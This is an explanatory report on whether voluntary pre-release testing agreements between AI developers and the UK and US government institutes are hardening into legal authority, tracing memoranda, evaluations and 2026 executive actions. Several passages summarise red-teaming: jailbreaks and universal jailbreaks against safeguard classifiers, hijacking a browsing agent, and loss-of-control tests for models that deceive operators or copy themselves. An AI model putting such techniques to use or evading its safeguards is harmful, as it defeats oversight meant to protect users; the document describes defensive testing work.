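# Whether voluntary pre-deployment testing agreements with AI developers harden into legal authority

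## What testing agreements are, and what would count as legal authority

A testing agreement is a written understanding under which an AI developer lets a government institute examine its models, usually before public release. Two institutes do most of this work. Britain founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Both rely on developers' consent, and a developer breaks no law if it refuses to hand over a model or stops cooperating.

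People disagree about whether such an arrangement turns into law over time, partly because the same record supports both views. AISI has tested more than 30 models, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Any future regulator would need the experience gained from this testing. But every pre-release test in these counts took place because a company allowed it, and a company with a working voluntary arrangement can use it to argue against a compulsory one.

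### Frontier models, and what the institutes look for in them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish the model (the trained neural network) from the system a company builds around it, which includes a user interface, filters and data connections. The difference matters to testers because some protections are part of the model, such as its training to refuse harmful requests, while others are added around it, such as classifiers, separate programs that scan questions and answers for dangerous content. No fixed threshold defines a frontier model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute says it picks systems that will probably match or surpass the best existing ones, using the computing power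 used in training as a rough guide, and acknowledges that this could miss other risky systems.

Much of the testing examines whether someone could misuse a model to help make a chemical or biological weapon, or to break into a computer network. Testers run automated sets of questions with marking schemes written by experts. They also have the model act as an agent on practice computer systems, where it has to find a hidden piece of text. Specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies take more effort. In these, some people attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model's help, others use existing tools such as internet search, and the testers compare the results.

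Institutes also test for loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists this as one of four priorities, along with misuse, harm to society and the strength of safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past these safeguards.

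CAISI has a narrower remit. Its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, commits it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center took that name in the second half of 2026, but the change did not affect the voluntary basis of its work. This report uses CAISI because nearly all the events at issue happened under the old name.

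### One test, from hand-over to report

AISI does much of the work before it sees the model, because release is often imminent by the time access begins. Its staff write out the experiments, the scoring rules and a draft report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make, and senior researchers and outside advisers comment. AISI gives the company one code name and the exercise another, and restricts the details to a named list of people.

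The developer then gives testers access to the model, often through an API, which lets them send it queries while it stays on the company's servers. Testers adjust their prompts and tools to get the best performance they can from the model, because a poor set-up would understate what a determined criminal could do with it. They run automated tests first, which AISI estimates take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers probe the model manually for a week or two. A large jump in ability leads to full expert attacks and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. AISI described this sequence as an ideal it was still working towards.

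The institute reports to the developer before release, and the developer decides how to respond. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a well-documented case in which this process repeated. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again, with the work continuing through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Some reports led to engineering fixes in the product, and others led to changes in policy enforcement or further training of OpenAI's classifiers. Both parties had an interest in calling the exercise a success, but these changes are evidence that the testing was more than a formality.

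The public sees little of this. AISI has shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. Companies also influence what is published. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic's outside evaluators may publish their work after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted it. OpenAI has the final say over which excerpts enter its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

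Developers also control how long a test lasts. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, compiles the testing periods that companies have disclosed, using company documents, an AI model's help and some spot checks. AISI had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 early the next year. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. By AISI's own estimates, three days is roughly enough for the automated tests and leaves no time for the manual ones. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

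### What each kind of access reveals

Time is only one limit on testers' access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also sorts access by how far testers can see into the model and how much the company tells them about it. Its main concern is false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous ability the model has.

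With ordinary query access, a tester types requests and reads the answers, much as a customer would. This can show that a model gives dangerous help, but it is far weaker evidence that a model cannot give it, because testers can try only a small fraction of possible requests. A refusal is also ambiguous, since the model may lack the knowledge or its safeguards may be blocking the answer.

Testing versions without the safeguards resolves much of that ambiguity. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, and can switch off the classifiers around it. Testers can then measure the most the model can do, and compare it with the protected version to see how much the safeguards limit it. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave both institutes versions ranging from completely unprotected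 to fully guarded, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it helps testers tell a real limit of ability from a refusal or apparent underperformance. OpenAI also showed AISI the reasoning of its safety monitor, the model that checks for misuse, which helped the testers find weak points faster.

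Internal documents help testers decide where to look for weaknesses. Anthropic gave the institutes' staff the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules for this purpose. Testers can also get clues about what a model may have learned from documents about its training data, and outsiders can use a company's own test results to check its claims.

Deeper access lets testers see the activity inside the network as it runs and the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and lets them train the model further on their own data. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods uncovered harmful behaviour that testers had missed when they could only question the model. Companies seldom give this much access. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI and xAI reported no technical access deeper than a helpful-only model, Google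 DeepMind reported query access with the filters off, and Meta had published nothing about external testing of Llama 4.

The companies have rational grounds for their reluctance. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google funded, list theft of the model and leaks of trade secrets among the risks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the risks but think developers can contain them with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides for itself whether such measures are enough.

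### What a memorandum binds anyone to do

Most testing agreements take the form of a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do. In a contract, the parties mean to bind themselves in law, and one that breaks its promise may have to pay damages. A memorandum typically includes a sentence ruling this out. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, from December 2025, the company promises AISI "priority technical access" for 36 months, but the parties declare the document "voluntary, not legally binding". The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* contains the same declaration. If a developer withheld its next model, the government could complain but could not sue.

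It could not impose a fine either, because fines require a statute and none backs these documents. Jackson (2024) drew this contrast in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, when the first American memoranda appeared. Violating SB 1047, a California safety bill then awaiting the governor's decision, would have brought penalties, whereas breaking a memorandum would not. A developer that walks away may still harm its reputation, lose the institutes' free expertise or provoke legislators, but how much these consequences matter depends on the political climate.

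Binding terms can exist alongside a memorandum, and they may favour the developer. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's pre-release evaluators work under non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval to publish confidential findings. An evaluator can therefore be legally bound to secrecy even though the company has no legal duty to give it access.

### Five levels of authority

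Legal authority here means a power set by law to obtain access, or to delay or stop a release, whether or not the developer agrees. Several steps lie between a friendly understanding and a power of that kind:

1. **Informal consent.** At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms agreed to a voluntary scheme for testing before release, as described in the Jersey Evening Post's *UK and US to partner on safety testing AI models*.
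2. **A written agreement that does not bind.** OpenAI and Anthropic signed such memoranda in August 2024, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.
3. **An institute set up by statute, without power over developers.** An act that gave AISI or CAISI a permanent mandate and left every developer free to refuse would belong here.
4. **A legal duty on developers to give access.** The EU's AI Act of 2024 obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the code of practice commits companies that sign it to giving independent outside evaluators access, information and time.
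5. **A power to delay or stop a release.** Medicines regulators have it, since a company may not sell a new drug until they approve it. The US executive order of June 2026 does not confer it on anyone, as Tech Times noted in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Only levels 4 and 5 are legal authority. Level 3 would make an institute harder for a new government to close, but a developer could still turn its staff away. The scale measures an institute's power, not the quality of its tests. Under level 2 agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institutes unprotected models and internal documents. The European code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means in practice. A legal duty could, in principle, provide less access than a company offers voluntarily.

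Level 5 requires the most mature science, because a regulator that stops a release needs tests it can defend. AISI has written that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe because the field is too young. Later sections place each case on this scale.

### Three predictions

One school of thought expects voluntary access to lead to law. The British government presented AISI this way, saying that the institute is "not a regulator" and is not responsible for release decisions, but that its findings will inform regulation. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created it, said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". In this view, officials learn what to ask for, developers get used to being asked, and legislators eventually make the existing practice law. If this is right,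 we would expect later laws to copy the agreements' terms and rely on the institutes' staff. The fact that a law came after the agreements is only weak evidence that they led to it, because an accident or an election might have produced the law anyway.

Others expect access to stay dependent on consent, and to shrink when the interests of developer and government diverge. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing. In September Anthropic withheld a successor, Mythos 5.1, from AISI until after release, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. This counts as evidence for that view, though a single withdrawal can have other causes, including pressure from another government. Repeated cases in which access followed the developer's interest would be much stronger evidence.

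The remaining prediction is that voluntary testing replaces law. Jackson reported in 2024 that the leading companies preferred voluntary oversight to mandates, and that OpenAI, Google and Meta had written to California lawmakers objecting to SB 1047. When OpenAI's federal agreement became public the same week, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was "important that this happens at the national level". This is decent evidence of what the companies wanted, but it doesn't show whether legislators went along. Showing that would require a speech, a veto message or a committee report that gives voluntary testing as a reason not to act.

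More than one of these outcomes can occur, in different countries or one after another in the same country. A statute at level 3 would be the hardest to interpret, since it could be a step towards binding duties or the point where lawmakers stop. Its other clauses would help show which. A timetable for deciding whether to make testing compulsory would favour the preparation view. Preemption, a federal override of state laws on the same subject, would favour the replacement view if Congress put no duty in their place.

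## The American testing agreements, 2024 to 2026

The American agreements began at level 2 of the five-level scale in August 2024 and were still there in late 2026. By then, a new president had taken office, the institute had lost the word "safety" from its name, and three more developers had signed up. The American testers started with publicly available test sets and later learned to break into a product that OpenAI had already launched. The only federal rule requiring AI developers to tell the government about their most powerful models ended in January 2025.

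### What OpenAI and Anthropic signed

CAISI, then still the US AI Safety Institute, announced a memorandum with each company on 29 August 2024. According to NIST, its parent agency, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The parties would also jointly research how to measure models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with Britain's AISI.

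Britain's AISI had already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024 and had shared the results with the Americans, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The same article contrasts the memoranda with the voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration. The commitments covered the companies' own conduct, whereas the memoranda let officials examine the models.

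The full texts of the memoranda do not appear to be public. NIST's announcement doesn't cover confidentiality, how much notice a company should give of a new model, how long the agreements run or how either side can leave. It also doesn't define "major", so an outsider can't tell whether a company could launch a significant upgrade without offering it for testing.

The announcement also cites no statute that entitles the institute to see a model. NIST presented the work as an extension of its long-standing role in measurement science, building on President Biden's executive order on AI and the companies' earlier commitments.

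CAISI has signed a more formal agreement with at least one other partner. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with a non-profit that builds software for secure computation between organisations. Federal law provides for CRADAs and sets rules for the inventions and confidential information they produce. A CRADA with a developer might settle some of the questions that the announcement of the memoranda leaves open, but it would not compel anyone to be tested, since a company can decline to sign.

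### Two joint evaluations

The first public results came less than three months after the signing. AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them on 19 November. They did the same with OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December, and published those results on 18 December.

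Each institute ran its own tests, and many of these treated the model as an agent. The testers' software sent the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of everything it had tried. The model replied with its reasoning and a proposed command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result, repeating this process until the model finished or ran out of steps. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in the prompts or tools, then ran the full set.

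The main scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its earlier version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test (institute) | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
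| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. Sonnet's deficit of 2.5 points on the 40 hacking challenges means it solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved, and this was the only area in which the institutes saw it clearly surpass existing models. Yet on AISI's hacking tasks, o1 scored ten points below the best comparison model, so the choice of test mattered a good deal.

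The scores may also be inconsistent. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% in November on improving machine-learning models. In December it was listed among the comparison models, but the best of them scored only 49%. Either the testers left Sonnet out of that test or its score fell because they had changed the set-up, and NIST's summary doesn't specify which. An unexplained difference like this would matter a lot at level 5, though it hardly matters in exploratory research.

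In biology, the American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Sonnet scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from scientific papers. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. AISI withheld its own biology findings for both models.

Both institutes also got past Sonnet's safeguards. Publicly available jailbreaks defeated the built-in protections in most of the American tests, and AISI found that it could routinely get round them. Anthropic had these findings before it released the model, and the decision to release it was Anthropic's alone. That decision may have been reasonable, since the institutes had tested only one version of the safeguards and acknowledged that developers have other ways to prevent misuse. The published results for o1 contain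 no safeguard tests.

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit to release. The institutes expected ordinary users to find better techniques than their testers had found in the time available, including more thorough ways around the safeguards. They had also spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could get from the model.

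For the o1 tests, the American institute brought in specialists from other government agencies. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. This meant a small institute could draw on knowledge, some of it secret, that private evaluators would struggle to get.

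### The compulsory rule that disappeared

While this testing was going on, a binding federal rule partly overlapped with it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order required companies to report to the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model known at the time had used. They had to describe the training, say how they protected the model from theft, and hand over the results of their own safety tests.

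The order required companies to report to the government but not to give officials access to their models, so it fell short of level 4. The memoranda gave the government more access, because its staff could run their own tests instead of relying on the companies' results. But the order's reporting requirement was legally binding.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duty, but the memoranda continued. Congress had not replaced the duty by June of that year, when the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that no federal law gave the government broad regulatory authority over AI.

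The American case suggests that voluntary agreements can outlast an executive order, but it doesn't show that they outlast law in general. An executive order is about the easiest kind of binding rule to remove, because the next president can cancel it with a signature, while repealing a statute takes both houses of Congress and usually the president as well. The American record contains no federal statute on AI testing to compare with the agreements.

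Interests probably explain better than legal form why the memoranda survived and the reporting duty did not. Trump had campaigned against Biden's order, and the reporting duty burdened companies. The memoranda gave officials an early look at new technology and gave developers free expert advice, and nobody had much to gain from ending them. The new administration also kept the institute, although it had grown out of the revoked order. This suggests that a voluntary arrangement can survive a change of government if the new administration finds it useful, though it may want to use the arrangement for a different purpose.

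### From safety to security

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, restructured the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main government contact for AI testing and research, and its other tasks included unclassified evaluations, according to a House Science Committee hearing briefing (2026). The following month the White House published its national AI strategy, America's AI Action Plan, and in it directed CAISI to work with leading American developers to protect private companies from AI security risks such as hackers, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

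Observers expected CAISI to shift from making AI safer to speeding up its development. CAISI's remit narrowed, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that it kept testing models. It published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely.

CAISI's best-documented success also came after the change of name. In July 2025 its staff found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for a user on a computer, including on websites where the user has logged in. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. The testers first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then got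 past those protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

CAISI learned how the system was built through early access to the product, but OpenAI's account suggests that the decisive work came after the launch, so users may have been exposed until the fix. The episode is therefore a better argument for continuing access than for testing before release, and the 2024 memoranda provided for both.

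At Anthropic, both institutes tested the Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic patched some of these, but in one case it rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards because it judged that a patch would leave it open to similar attacks. The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew whether an attack was getting closer to success, and they built software that improved attacks automatically. They also advised Anthropic on what evidence its risk claims needed and how to monitor a model after public release.

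These accounts come from the companies, which published them on the same day in September 2025. CAISI's statement two weeks later contained no technical findings and referred readers to the companies' posts. Britain's AI Security Institute did the same. The main facts are probably right, since both institutes endorsed the accounts and could have objected to false ones. But this was a change from late 2024, when the institutes published results under their own names, including unflattering ones about Sonnet's safeguards.

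### New terms and three more developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the first two, they cover joint research and evaluations before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure combines tests before and after release, and NIST doesn't list the models, so the number of pre-release tests is unclear.

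The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had changed too. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST says the parties renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but the announcement doesn't compare the old and new terms.

The wording of the 2026 announcement suggests new priorities. It focuses on national security and international competition and doesn't mention Britain, whereas the 2024 announcement focused on safety research and gave Britain's AISI a part in the feedback to companies. The agreements now support testing in classified environments, although Lutnick's instructions a year earlier had concerned unclassified work. Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from across government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a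 group of specialists from several agencies.

The announcement came a day after press reports that the White House was considering executive action on AI, including government clearance of new models before release. The timing doesn't show whether the agreements were a first step towards such a power or the companies' attempt to prevent it, because the parties must have started negotiating well before the reports appeared.

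Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. There is no sign that the agreements themselves ended. But the department is not treating them as public commitments if it can withdraw even their description without giving a reason.

### Money, leadership and silence

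CAISI does this work with little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million and considers it too small for the tasks in the AI Action Plan. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If Transformer used the $15 million figure, its funding comparison and the Associated Press's both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, and the sources disagree only about the American one. NIST's announcements give no headcount for CAISI.

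Few people in Washington seem to defend this level of funding. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). OpenAI has also asked for a stronger center. This support had not led to a larger budget by November.

The center also lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the head of NIST was still running CAISI as acting director.

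Public reports stopped in the meantime. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed an account from unnamed sources that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. By November, officials had also asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the center more influence and perhaps more money.

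In the United States, the government did more to weaken the arrangement than the companies did. None of these setbacks came from a developer withdrawing its consent, which is the usual worry about voluntary testing. A level 3 statute, which some bills in Congress propose, would address part of the problem on the government's side.

### Expertise, norms and the possibility of refusal

The American testers seem to have become more expert. In 2024 they relied on public question sets and public jailbreaks. A year later they were finding new flaws in commercial products and chaining them together, with access to unprotected models and live data from the safeguards. They must also have learned a good deal about running such tests quickly from the 40 or more evaluations. It is less clear how much of that knowledge remains, because the center has lost staff as well as directors, and a small team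 loses a lot when an experienced tester leaves.

Norms have developed unevenly. By May 2026, five major developers had agreements, and handing over a model without its safeguards had become common. Two administrations with very different views on AI regulation had continued the practice. OpenAI now argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with CAISI providing the lasting capacity. This is decent evidence that at least one developer accepts government testing as normal. The same document calls for a single national regime, so it fits the preparation view and the replacement view about equally well.

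Cooperation has not extended to release decisions. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and nothing in its announcements makes a launch depend on a test result. Testing has also become less open since the joint reports of 2024. If Congress wrote the practice of late 2026 into law unchanged, the tests would be confidential and developers could ignore the results.

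CAISI would have few options if a developer refused to hand over a new model. It could test the public version after launch, as any customer can. If the developer published the trained network for download, as DeepSeek does, CAISI could also remove the safeguards itself. It could only send ordinary queries to a closed model, and would learn nothing until the public already had access.

The center could also tell the commerce secretary or the White House that a company had refused testing. A developer that sells to federal agencies, or wants favourable treatment on other matters, would have reason to take a call from either of them seriously. Such pressure can work, but it depends on the company's relations with the president of the day, which the center doesn't control. It could also publicize the refusal, which might worry the company's customers and investors, but the halt on publication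 has made that threat less credible.

The testing framework that followed President Trump's June 2026 executive order is also voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. NIST's announcements mention no refusals, though a center that relies on goodwill would have little reason to publicise one.

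## The June 2026 executive order and the pressure that followed

CAISI can do little when a developer refuses a test, but other parts of the US government have much more power. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to submit their strongest models for review and ruled out using the scheme as a licensing system. Ten days later the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to take its two newest models offline worldwide. The department relied on a 2018 export statute, and Anthropic's testing agreement did not protect the company.

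### How Mythos changed the White House's position

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected firms, including Apple, Google and CrowdStrike, under a programme called Project Glasswing. GZERO Media reports that three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss the danger to banks. On 17 April the administration met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

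In February the same administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose columnist discloses a fiancé at Anthropic, reports that some officials were now helping agencies get around that ban. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from roughly 50 companies to 120, so officials were already trying to influence who could use a model before any order addressed access.

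Officials considered several kinds of review. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office discussed having the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, went further and said that future models might reach the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Such a requirement would have been level 5 on the five-level scale. Other officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, and the eventual order came much closer to their position.

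Mythos was probably the main reason for the change, though not the only one. One of Axios' sources said that work on the Pentagon proposal had begun before the model appeared. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos' hacking abilities, so the White House could not treat the problem as one company's. The leading developers cooperated, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that they did so to avoid "more draconian steps". This is the motive we would expect if voluntary testing replaces law.

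### The draft dropped on 21 May

The White House invited the leaders of five companies to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

Testing would have been voluntary under the draft order, according to the leaked text quoted by PPC Land (2026). Developers could give the government access "for a period of up to 90 days" before they released a model to other trusted partners, and a separate clause ruled out mandatory licensing. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* contradicts this text by describing the draft as "90-day mandatory testing".

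Even so, it met strong opposition. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, called Trump on the morning of the ceremony. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory, according to a Politico story relayed by Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to the president in the hours before the cancellation. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Others in the industry had narrower questions, such as whether giving Washington 90 days of exclusive access would stop them from letting allied governments test a model.

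Like people who support voluntary testing as a step towards law, Sacks expected it to become compulsory, which is why he wanted to stop it early. His fear doesn't show that this expectation is right, but it suggests one way the process could fail, because opponents who expect a voluntary scheme to become compulsory have a reason to fight the voluntary version.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, both legal scholars, concluded that the administration's AI policy went no further than voluntary cooperation. They acknowledged that a 90-day wait would be costly and that letting officials help choose early users would allow them to pick winners. But they argued that having no settled process would be worse, because the government would get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and would be likely to overreach when a serious threat arrived.

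Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, without a ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the scheme's drafters now also had to consult the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the revised order practically the same as the earlier version and thought the fear that voluntary review would become mandatory still applied.

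### What the signed order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how well models can hack. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

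The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It has three steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect confidential information and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government work together to select trusted partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

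Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although many accounts describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. A developer that followed every step could therefore release the model publicly much later than 30 days after first giving the government access.

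CAISI has a small part in this design. The order lists the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, among the officials to consult, but it doesn't name CAISI. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the order as building on Commerce's existing testing arrangements and adding classified evaluation by national security agencies. Voluntary testing so expanded, but the order gave an intelligence agency the power to decide which models count.

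Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. WilmerHale concludes that the government has no veto and that participating developers keep control of their release dates. The framework is at level 2 at most, because companies may decline the procedure it offers.

This protection is narrow because section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority that an agency already has by law. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Clauses like these are routine in executive orders, but here they meant that an official with a separate statutory power could still use it against a model, and that a developer couldn't win a lawsuit merely by citing the promise of voluntariness.

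The scheme could also become binding more slowly. WilmerHale expects that parts of it may appear in procurement standards and contracts, especially for government contractors. A supplier would then have to meet the terms to keep its contract, without any new act of Congress. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the institutions it creates, including the NSA's classified benchmarks. A later administration that wanted compulsory review would already have much of what it needed, as Sacks had feared.

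### The export-control directive

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

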